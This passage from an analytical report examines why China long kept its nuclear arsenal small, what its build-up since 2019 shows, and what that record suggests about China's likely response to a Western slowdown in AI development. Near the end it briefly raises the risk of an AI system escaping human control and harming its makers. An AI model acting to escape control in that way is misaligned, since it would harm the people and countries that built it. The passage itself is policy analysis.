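China did not join the reductions either. In 1982 it told the United Nations that it would take part once the superpowers had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. As those cuts came within reach, Chinese officials dropped the 50 per cent figure and called for "drastic" reductions without saying how large. By 2019 the American stockpile was 84 per cent below its 1985 level and the Russian one 89 per cent below, but China still said that the two largest nuclear powers had to cut further first. More recently, according to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*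 (Zhao, 2024), Chinese officials have added the political condition that China and the United States should stabilise their relationship before dealing with nuclear issues.

China had a military reason to stay out of American and Russian arms control treaties. These required each side to tell the other where its missiles were, and Wu explains that revealing the locations of China's silos would weaken its deterrent. A country with thousands of warheads could still deter an attack after disclosing its missile sites, but China relied on secrecy to protect its few dozen ICBMs.

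Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because China could have promised to stay below, say, 300 warheads without revealing where they were. Outsiders could not easily have checked such a promise, but they could not check China's pledge of no first use either. China kept the option of building more by changing its conditions and never offering a ceiling.

### What scarcity still explains

A defender of the Means explanation could argue that the test should begin later than 1990. After inflation, the defence budget hardly grew between 1986 and 1994, and in 1998 Hua was still describing old missiles that the military could not replace. Wealth also takes time to become military power. A missile ordered in 2000 might not have entered service until 2010 or later, so a fair test would cover only about ten or fifteen years before 2019.

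China had also stopped making fissile material and could not have restarted quickly. Heginbotham and colleagues noted that a large reprocessing plant China was discussing with the French company Areva would not operate until about 2030, and that other new plants would also take years to build. China therefore could not turn its new wealth into thousands of warheads before 2019.

The argument that money went to conventional forces first is weaker. These forces were expensive, but the government chose to prioritise them, and it kept defence spending at little more than 1 per cent of GDP. Heginbotham and colleagues thought the military could easily have afforded a modest shift towards nuclear weapons, partly because retiring old missiles would offset some of the cost.

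These delays also don't explain why China added new ICBMs so slowly. It began deploying the DF-31 in 2006, but by 2015 it had only 30 to 35 DF-31s and DF-31As, an average of fewer than four a year. Unless technical faults held up production, China had the money, engineers and stored plutonium to build them much faster.

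## What does the build-up since 2019 show about the earlier restraint?

After 2019 China began to use the means it had left largely idle, and within about seven years its arsenal had more than doubled. A build-up after a country grows rich fits the Means explanation, but it does not show that China's leaders had always wanted a bigger force and were only waiting until they could build one. The build-up came a decade or more after China could have started, and by then the country also had a new leader and a more hostile relationship with the United States.

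### The new force

In 2019 China had between the low 200s and 290 warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that it had about 600 by July 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the total at 620 in January 2026, only 20 more than a year earlier (Choi, 2026, *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*). The US Defense Department projects more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. In its annual report of December 2025, the department called China's military build-up "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*).

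China added about 50 warheads a year on average between 2019 and the start of 2026. It would have to add about 75 a year to reach the 1,000 that the United States projects by the end of 2030. If it added only 20 in 2025, it is behind that projection. American forecasts of the growth of China's arsenal were too high for decades, and this one may be too.

The most visible change is the new missile silos. In 2020, after nearly three decades of moving its missiles onto mobile launchers, China began building about 320 silos in three desert fields. Researchers outside China found them on satellite images in 2021, and Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills. SIPRI reported that the fields now hold about 100 missiles, some of which may carry warheads. The missile force has also reportedly had faults, including silo lids that would not open.

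China also keeps more of its force ready to fire. SIPRI estimates that it had about 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026, up from 24 a year earlier, though it still stores most of its warheads apart from their missiles. According to the Defense Department, China has begun to build the ability to launch on warning of an attack. But Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, wrote that China's early-warning system still had serious weaknesses, and that the evidence would also fit a country preparing for a launch-on-warning posture without having decided to adopt it.

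The DF-26, a regional missile that China first showed in 2015, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead and is more accurate than the missile it replaces. It gives China better options for a limited nuclear strike in East Asia. With this missile, early warning and a wider range of weapons, China's nuclear force has moved closer to what was wanted by the military writers Johnston studied in the 1990s. But Cunningham noted that China still lacked a large or varied set of short-range nuclear weapons, which it would need to fight a limited nuclear war.

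Hui Zhang writes that the build-up uses warhead designs that China completed before it stopped nuclear testing in 1996. The plutonium is probably old too. If so, China already had the designs and plutonium for its second 300 warheads in 2005. It still needed better missiles to carry them and money for the silos, but Cunningham takes the rapid growth of its conventional missile force as a sign that it could have built a much larger nuclear one.

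### Two forecasts of continued restraint

Cunningham and Fravel predicted in 2015 that China would keep its strategy of assured retaliation and make only a "modest quantitative increase" in its ICBMs. They thought an arms race unlikely. Some of the Chinese experts they interviewed expected little growth in the force that could reach the United States. Others expected it to grow to 100 or 200 missiles, which Cunningham and Fravel found more plausible.

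Cunningham and Fravel correctly expected China to respond to American missile defences with more missiles, but they underestimated how many its leaders would want. China had about 60 ICBMs in 2015. By late 2022 it had about 140 by unofficial estimates, or 300 according to the Pentagon, and the new silos alone have room for 320.

Cunningham and Fravel's sources help to explain the mistake. They did their interviews in Beijing in 2014 but could not talk to anyone who planned or operated the nuclear force. Many of China's own nuclear experts did not see the build-up coming either. According to Zhao, shortly before the discovery of the silos, senior experts, including military ones, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. Leveringhaus (2025) argues that these experts have lost influence. Cunningham and Fravel probably described expert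 opinion accurately, but it had become a poor guide to what the leadership would do.

They also mentioned scholars who had predicted the opposite. Austin Long and Brendan Green had written that if China was like past rising powers, "it will not accept decisive nuclear inferiority in perpetuity". Long and Green predicted the direction of change more accurately, although China is still far behind the United States.

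Logan (2017), in *Hard Constraints on China's Nuclear Forces*, thought China was unlikely to achieve a nuclear "breakout" in the near term, meaning either a force for fighting a nuclear war or a sprint to parity with the United States. His reasons were that Chinese leaders believed a few warheads could deter an enemy, and that China lacked the material and the warhead designs for a much larger or more varied force. He estimated that China had 1.8 tonnes of plutonium, enough for at most 250 to 450 warheads, and that its smallest warhead weighed about 500 kilograms.

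China now has at least 150 more warheads than Logan's upper limit. He had used the older estimate of China's plutonium, and Zhang's estimate of 2.9 tonnes explains most of the gap. China had also tested much lighter warheads than Logan knew about. He was right that China would not quickly reach parity, and he recognised that it had the economic and industrial base for a breakout.

Logan's mistake about plutonium weakens the Means explanation as well as his forecast. China had enough plutonium for twice the 250 or 300 warheads at which it stopped. If the true figure had been 1.8 tonnes, a shortage of material would have been a good reason to stop there.

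Both forecasts also came too early to account for the decision on the scale of the new force, which Hui Zhang dates to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16. Cunningham and Fravel did their interviews before the reforms, and Logan published about a year after them, when outsiders could not yet see the results. All three scholars may therefore have been right about earlier leaders' beliefs, but they were wrong to assume that Xi would share them.

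### A response to American weapons

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) attributes the build-up to the growing rivalry between China and the United States. A security dilemma arises when one country's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. This one is "entangled" because it involves conventional as well as nuclear weapons. An American conventional missile that could destroy a Chinese nuclear launcher gives China a reason to build more launchers, even if the United States adds no nuclear weapons.

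China had reason to worry about whether it could retaliate after an American first strike. Cunningham cites a Chinese scholar's estimate that in 2010 China would have had a 38 per cent chance of retaliating successfully against the continental United States if the attack had caught its forces at their normal level of readiness, and a 90 per cent chance if they had been at full alert. Another study found that between 10 and 27 Chinese warheads would have survived such a strike in 2017.

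The new silos make such an attack much harder. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of 320 silos would need 640 warheads. That is about 40 per cent of the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States before the treaty expired this year. The attacker would also have to find and destroy China's mobile missiles.

Zhao does not think American weapons were the main cause of the build-up. The United States improved its forces gradually, and China had not responded with a large build-up to earlier shocks, such as President Reagan's announcement of a vast missile defence programme in 1983 or the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. He also argues that silos are a costly way to overcome missile defences, and that decoys or manoeuvrable missiles would have been better. Finally, he questions why China, if it was responding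 to American weapons, denied the build-up instead of blaming Washington.

The example of 1983 is weak, because the United States was then nearly China's ally. The example of 2002 is better, though China was slowly developing new missiles at the time. Zhao accepts that having many silos helps against a first strike. Chinese experts saw missile defence as the most serious threat, but some told Cunningham and Fravel that they also feared a first strike that left only a few missiles for the defences to stop. The denials could also have had a military purpose, since a half-finished silo field is an easy target.

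Cunningham now thinks that American weapons explain only part of the build-up and that other causes were probably at work. Chinese experts had become steadily more worried, but not enough to explain a change on this scale, and China's reaction was "more dramatic than in the past". One possibility is that China is preparing for a war over Taiwan and wants a stronger nuclear force to stop the United States from threatening it with nuclear weapons. That would require planners of conventional war to influence nuclear plans, which they have not always done in China.

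### Xi Jinping and the value of strength

Zhao's own explanation is that Xi expected the United States to become more hostile as China caught up with it, and thought a stronger nuclear force would make Washington treat China with more respect. In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi told the Second Artillery to build a "powerful" missile force, a word that earlier leaders had rarely used for it. In 2016 he told the Rocket Force to speed up its development, and in 2018 he told the navy that its nuclear forces must "massively develop". In March 2021, as relations with the West worsened, he called for faster work on the strategic deterrent.

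Xi also praised Russia for putting nuclear weapons first while its economy was declining and it had to "tighten its belt". Deng had made the opposite choice, telling the army to wait until China was richer. Xi's remark suggests that he would have wanted a stronger nuclear force even in a poorer China, and that he and Deng differed in their priorities as well as in the money they had.

Earlier leaders also valued nuclear weapons for the status they brought. Deng said in 1988 that without them China could not be called a major power, and Jiang Zemin and his successor Hu Jintao wanted a nuclear force that suited China's standing. Yet all three were content with fewer than 300 warheads. A desire for status therefore can't explain the build-up by itself, and Xi must also have thought that status now required many more weapons.

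In his 2026 review, Zhao puts more weight on means, writing that restraint faded as China grew richer. But in his 2024 report he writes that earlier leaders were sceptical of the military's calls for expansion, and that Xi removed the limits they had set. If so, those leaders were refusing weapons the military wanted. This supports the Choice explanation for the years after Mao, although they may have refused some requests because of the cost.

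The change under Xi also complicates the Organisational explanation. The Rocket Force, the navy and the air force now all have nuclear weapons and an interest in getting more, so the military can argue for expansion more effectively than before. But Zhao traces this influence to Xi's support. He reports that Chinese experts had a modest debate in about 2016 over whether to expand the arsenal, and that Xi's preference made the debate irrelevant.

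### A higher standard, or a bid for parity?

On another reading, China has kept its old purpose but now aims for a higher standard, mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and both know it. This requires a much more capable nuclear force than minimum deterrence does, but not equal numbers. *Raising the minimum* (Goldstein 2022) describes the build-up as a significant adjustment of China's traditional minimum deterrence. Cunningham similarly thinks China probably wants to stop the United States from being able to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. She writes that many strategists would call this reasonable and overdue.

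Some American officials and analysts think China wants parity. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes a statement that China may achieve it "within the next four or five years". China already has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia, according to SIPRI, but it is far from parity in warheads. Matching the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads would take 14.8 tonnes of plutonium at 4 kilograms each, about 12 tonnes more than Zhang thinks China has. Producing the extra 12 tonnes would take 30 years at the rate of the two old reactors in 1979. Producing enough to match only the 1,550 deployed American warheads would take about eight years. China's new fast reactors might shorten these times, but not to four or five years for the whole stockpile.

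There is also little sign that China seeks parity. Zhao found no evidence of this goal in the statements of Chinese leaders, who talk instead of "asymmetric" means of balancing a stronger enemy. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Cheng (2026) also thinks China probably does not seek parity, but will keep expanding its arsenal as its leaders think their surroundings require. Zhao suspects that the leaders decide one step at a time, in which case even they may not know where the build-up will end.

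### Why the silos cannot reveal the motive

The earlier formula, N = R ÷ (s × p), shows why it is hard to choose between these readings by counting missiles. The table starts from the earlier example, in which China needs 20 missiles.

| | Warheads that must arrive (R) | Share surviving an attack (s) | Share passing defences (p) | Missiles needed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old force | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 20 |
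| Stronger American weapons, same standard | 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 160 |
| Same American weapons, higher standard | 32 | 0.2 | 1 | 160 |

If American weapons improve enough to halve s and cut p by three quarters, China needs 160 missiles to achieve what 20 did before. If American weapons stay the same but China's leaders decide that 32 warheads must arrive, they also need 160. Satellite images would show the same silos in both cases. Cunningham warns more generally that there are "clear limits" to inferring China's goals from its capabilities.

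The motives of earlier leaders are even harder to infer from the build-up. Deng, Jiang and Hu did not order it. They may have sincerely believed that 200 warheads were enough, and Xi may simply disagree.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose someone first considers the Means and Choice explanations equally likely. They put the chance of a large build-up after 2015 at 80 per cent if the Means explanation is right. If the Choice explanation is right, they put it at 30 per cent, because a new threat or leader might still cause one. The build-up alone would then make the Means explanation about 2.7 times (0.8 ÷ 0.3) as likely as the Choice explanation.

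But the years before 2015 are evidence too. China was growing rich, had spare plutonium and added very few warheads. Suppose the chance of this was 30 per cent on the Means explanation and 80 per cent on the Choice explanation. Taking both periods together gives:

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3) = 1

The two explanations are again equally likely. These percentages are only guesses, and someone who thinks China could not afford a larger force until about 2010 would rate the Means explanation as more likely. Still, anyone who counts the build-up as evidence has to count the long delay before it as well.

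The build-up rules out the simplest version of the Choice explanation, in which China had permanently settled how many weapons were enough. It is less of a problem for the version that fits Deng's 1981 remark that China would have more "if they have more".

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

China's actions over the next ten years should help show whether it kept its earlier arsenal small by choice or for lack of means. Its old fissile material is probably enough for 700 to 830 warheads, so the most useful evidence will come when its arsenal reaches that limit.

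| What might happen | Which explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| China stops at about 800 warheads, although its new reactors could supply plutonium for more | Choice, with a higher idea of what is enough |
| China stops at about 800 because it can't produce more material | Means |
| China passes 1,500 and keeps building towards the American total | Means, since this would suggest that only inability had kept it from competing |
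| The United States limits its missile defences and China then slows down | Threat |
| Relations improve, American forces stay the same, and China keeps building at the same pace | Not Threat |
| Xi's successor ends the build-up while American forces stay the same | Choice, since leaders' beliefs would have made the difference |

None of these outcomes would be conclusive. A halt at 1,000 might reflect a weak economy, and growth past 1,500 might be a response to much larger American defences. Hui Zhang expects the size of the force to depend heavily on what the United States builds, so if American defences grow, the Threat explanation and a drive for parity could be hard to tell apart for many years.

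Documents from before 2012 would be better evidence of the earlier motives. Goldstein reports that Beijing deliberated for decades over whether to enlarge its arsenal, so there should be records of what the Second Artillery asked for and why the leaders said no. If they refused because China had other uses for the money, that would support a mixture of the Means and Choice explanations. If they refused in a year when the money was available, because they thought the existing missiles were enough to deter an attack, that would be the clearest evidence yet for the Choice explanation.

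## What does each explanation imply if Western developers slow AI?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

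The common objection to slowing Western AI development is that China would not wait. A delay to make Western systems safer does much less good if a Chinese developer uses it to get ahead with a less safe system. China's nuclear history is relevant because it shows what China's leaders did when they were far behind in a technology they considered vital, and what they did once they could build more weapons.

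Scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but they have rarely asked what China's small arsenal implies about its plans for AI. *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* comes closest, but it covers both technologies without predicting how China would respond to a Western slowdown. The predictions below are therefore this report's inferences from the nuclear record.

### How much a pause would give away

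Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, about 11 per cent in Gan's example. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion. As the gap closes there is less left to learn, so the follower needs 12 months, twice its original lag, to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

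The 12-month figure in the table below is Gan's. The others come from solving the same equation without diffusion, without growth in the follower's computing power, or without either.

| | Computing power keeps growing | Computing power stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Follower learns from the leader | 12 months | 15 months |
| Follower learns nothing from the leader | 20 months | 39 months |

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative, because Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimating them from data on the United States and China.

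In the same model, a complete three-month stop, the longest wait Amodei suggests, would let the follower close about a third of the gap. The leader would keep its lead after one such stop but could lose it after several in quick succession. China's actions during a slowdown therefore matter more the longer it lasts.

### Four predictions

If the Choice explanation is right, China's leaders have some idea of how much AI is enough, and they will slow down when they reach it even if a Western pause gives them a chance to overtake. They might be content to stay close enough behind that the United States could never use its AI to dictate to them. Deng's remark that China would have more "if they have more" suggests that what counts as enough may depend on what rivals have. If so, a slower West would lower the standard China has to meet.

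The Means explanation implies that China will advance as far as its chips, money and engineers allow, whatever Western developers do. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, similarly argue that China is behind in models and hardware and would gain most by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. They want the United States to deny China chips and to go as fast as it can. But if only means hold China back, strict chip controls would also protect a leader that chose to slow down, so this explanation supports denying China chips more than it supports going as fast as possible.

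On the Organisational explanation, China's response depends on which firms and ministries its leaders listen to. Cunningham's account of an earlier decision shows how this can work. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin told the military to find new ways of putting pressure on the United States, but he had no strong views about which weapons to buy. Small groups of officers studied the war in Kosovo and recommended cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles, and Jiang approved their recommendations. Cunningham also thinks the nuclear build-up has sped up since 2019 mainly because of a change in who influences nuclear strategy.

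If leaders handle AI in the same way, the people who draw up the options will have much influence. In the 1960s hardly anyone in China's army was qualified to argue for more warheads. Today China has AI companies with customers, investors and an interest in better models. Officials who worry about losing control of AI would have to compete with these companies for the leaders' attention, and a Western slowdown might strengthen those officials' case.

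On the Threat explanation, China's response depends on whether its leaders see a slowdown as reducing the danger they face. Cunningham argues that they urgently look for new weapons after a crisis shows them that they lack bargaining power, and otherwise carry on with existing plans. A Western slowdown might therefore change little by itself, but a confrontation over Taiwan during the slowdown could make China speed up.

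Chinese planners may not distinguish between American companies and the American government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, discusses AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. Chinese military researchers connected DeepMind's abilities with those of the United States more broadly, although the company is based in London. Chinese planners might therefore treat a slowdown by private firms as American restraint, but they might also treat one firm's next breakthrough as proof that the restraint was false.

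China also has reason to fear that American AI could weaken its nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that very advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. In the earlier formula, the first would reduce the share of China's missiles that survive an attack, and the second would reduce the share that get past the defences. Other analysts think countermeasures would defeat such systems. But if Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, an American slowdown that clearly covered military AI would have some value to them.

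Xi may respond differently to a slowdown. If he expanded the nuclear force because he thought apparent weakness invited American assertiveness, as Semafor summarises Zhao's view, he would probably keep developing AI during a Western pause, as a chance to stop looking weak.

### Why there may be no "enough" in AI

The Choice explanation is plausible for warheads because extra ones add little once a country can retaliate. But a better AI model can do more work, speed up more research and earn more money, and nobody has identified a level at which these gains stop.

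*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon. Military uses of AI could still produce an arms race, and AI's military value may have no obvious limit. Cunningham suggests that if AI gave China a large advantage on the conventional battlefield, China might aim to win a war outright instead of relying on threats to escalate it.

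Deng held back nuclear weapons because he wanted the money for factories and farms. A leader with the same priorities today would have good reason to push AI forward, since it promises economic growth. So even if Deng's restraint was entirely sincere, it doesn't follow that China would show the same restraint with AI.

The government also could not stop AI work as easily as it stopped making plutonium. The state owned the plutonium reactors and was their only customer, so it could stop production by cancelling its own orders. Private firms do much of China's AI development, and although the government has great power over them, they would lose business if they stopped advancing.

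Analysts disagree about how much being first in AI matters. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes AI as a winner-takes-all game in which countries would race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because they share the risk but only the winner gets the prize. Another Lowy article, on the writer Dan Wang's 2025 letter about China and Silicon Valley, criticises the word "race" because it implies a finish line. If being first brings lasting dominance, China has far more reason to exploit a pause than it had to build a few hundred more warheads. If there is no finish line, losing a few months matters less to either side, but there is still no natural place to stop.

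AI differs from nuclear weapons in one way that makes restraint more likely. An AI system that escapes human control could harm the country that built it, while a warhead in storage mainly endangers the enemy. Rendall and colleagues add this risk to the older ones of losing an arms race or starting a war. China's leaders could therefore want to slow down for their own safety, which hardly mattered when they decided how many missiles to build.

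### How quickly restraint can end

A country cannot secretly turn a small nuclear arsenal into a very large one in a few months, because it has to make the plutonium first. Other countries would have much less warning of a similar buildup in AI.

Gan examines a pause in which both countries agree to stop advancing but keep installing chips. Because they keep installing chips, the computing power available for cheating grows each month. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need less than six. In Gan's example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, this rises to almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never works.

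The AI Futures Project proposes such a pause between the United States and China, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. Dodge and Hochberg think effective inspection is impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or an attack on a computer network. Their objection is stronger against limits on how people use AI than against limits on large training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity. They also expect China to cheat, citing its conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. None of this evidence concerns China's nuclear forces.

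### The years when rivals did slow down

For most of the Cold War, China's rivals were building more weapons, so its behaviour in those years is weak evidence of how it would respond if rivals slowed down. The superpowers' combined stockpile grew until about 1986. China did not use the next two decades to catch up, although it had spare plutonium and became steadily richer.

China kept its arsenal small even when the superpowers cut theirs, which is the most encouraging part of the record for anyone who wants Western developers to slow down. But even after those cuts, China could not have overtaken the superpowers within a few years, however hard it tried. An AI developer six months behind a leader that has stopped can hope to pass it within about a year, so a pause in AI would create a temptation that China never had with nuclear weapons.

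US military technology also kept improving while the American stockpile shrank. Chinese strategists paid more attention to missile defences and precise conventional weapons than to the falling number of American warheads. If they look at AI in the same way, and the United States keeps working on military AI, a pause in training the largest models will not impress them much.

The danger to China and the size of its rivals' arsenals both fell after 1986, as the Cold War ended. China's restraint in those years therefore fits both the Choice explanation and the Threat explanation, which have different implications for AI. A Western AI slowdown during a period of hostility would be a new situation.

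### What China can do now

Chinese developers are short of computing power, and American policy is making the shortage worse. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences when overseas data centres give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Chinese companies had used Nvidia's processors in such centres without importing them.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the likely effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually puts out major releases about six months apart. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, and the new rule could delay the model until 2027.

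Z.AI's delay is also partly due to OpenAI and Anthropic becoming better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers have relied on this method. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the US government and American developers. In Gan's model, government pressure would slow the growth of the follower's computing power, and pressure from developers would reduce diffusion. With no such growth and no diffusion, the follower needed 39 months to catch up instead of 12. Actual measures will be much less complete, and Chinese firms are finding ways to get more from limited resources. Z.AI says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter model match models about three or four times as large.

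For now, a shortage of chips would limit how far China could exploit a slowdown. But the shortage also makes it hard to tell what China's leaders want. Closing the plutonium reactors was evidence of what they wanted because China could have kept the reactors running. Firms waiting for chips have no spare capacity to leave idle, so their slower releases are not evidence of restraint. In this respect, Chinese AI today is more like the nuclear programme of about 1970 than that of 1985, because plutonium was scarce in 1970.

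Chip controls could also affect what China's leaders want. Washington's new rule took effect on the day Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. If American developers slowed down while their government tightened the controls, Chinese leaders could easily conclude that the United States was trying to preserve its lead rather than becoming less dangerous. Controls that protect a slowing United States under the Means explanation might therefore provoke China under the Threat explanation.

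### What China's leaders seem to want

Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious Chinese effort, at least in public, to build it first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if people come to believe this story.

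Their evidence is mostly about public behaviour, which was a poor guide to the coming nuclear build-up.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as people at most mental work, defines the Party's AI strategy. He cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which already included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". But the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. The phrase shows that the government has long wanted broadly useful AI, but not that it has been trying to reach superintelligence first.

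Other Chinese statements suggest that Beijing would resist a limit on its AI progress. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, the Chinese delegate Wu Zhaohui said that every country had an "equal right to develop and use AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets China's position paper on AI governance as a warning against any framework that might contain China's progress. Such resistance would match China's refusal to offer a ceiling on its nuclear arsenal.

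In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he warned against creating "new historical injustices". Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his attendance as a sign that Beijing was turning AI from a technology priority into a central part of its geopolitical strategy.

At the same time, China has been willing to talk about safety. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Xi and Trump agreed at their May 2026 summit to launch a government dialogue on AI. In September, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. An article in China-US Focus notes that China has repeatedly said it does not seek an AI arms race, but it also describes both countries as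 speeding up military investment because they fear falling behind.

The Shenzhen talks in November produced little on the pace of AI development. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). So neither leader offered to slow down, and China has not had to decide how it would respond if the United States did.

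The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later described a narrower understanding, which Xinhua's account does not mention. He said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with advanced AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". Both countries could keep such a promise while developing AI as fast as they can.
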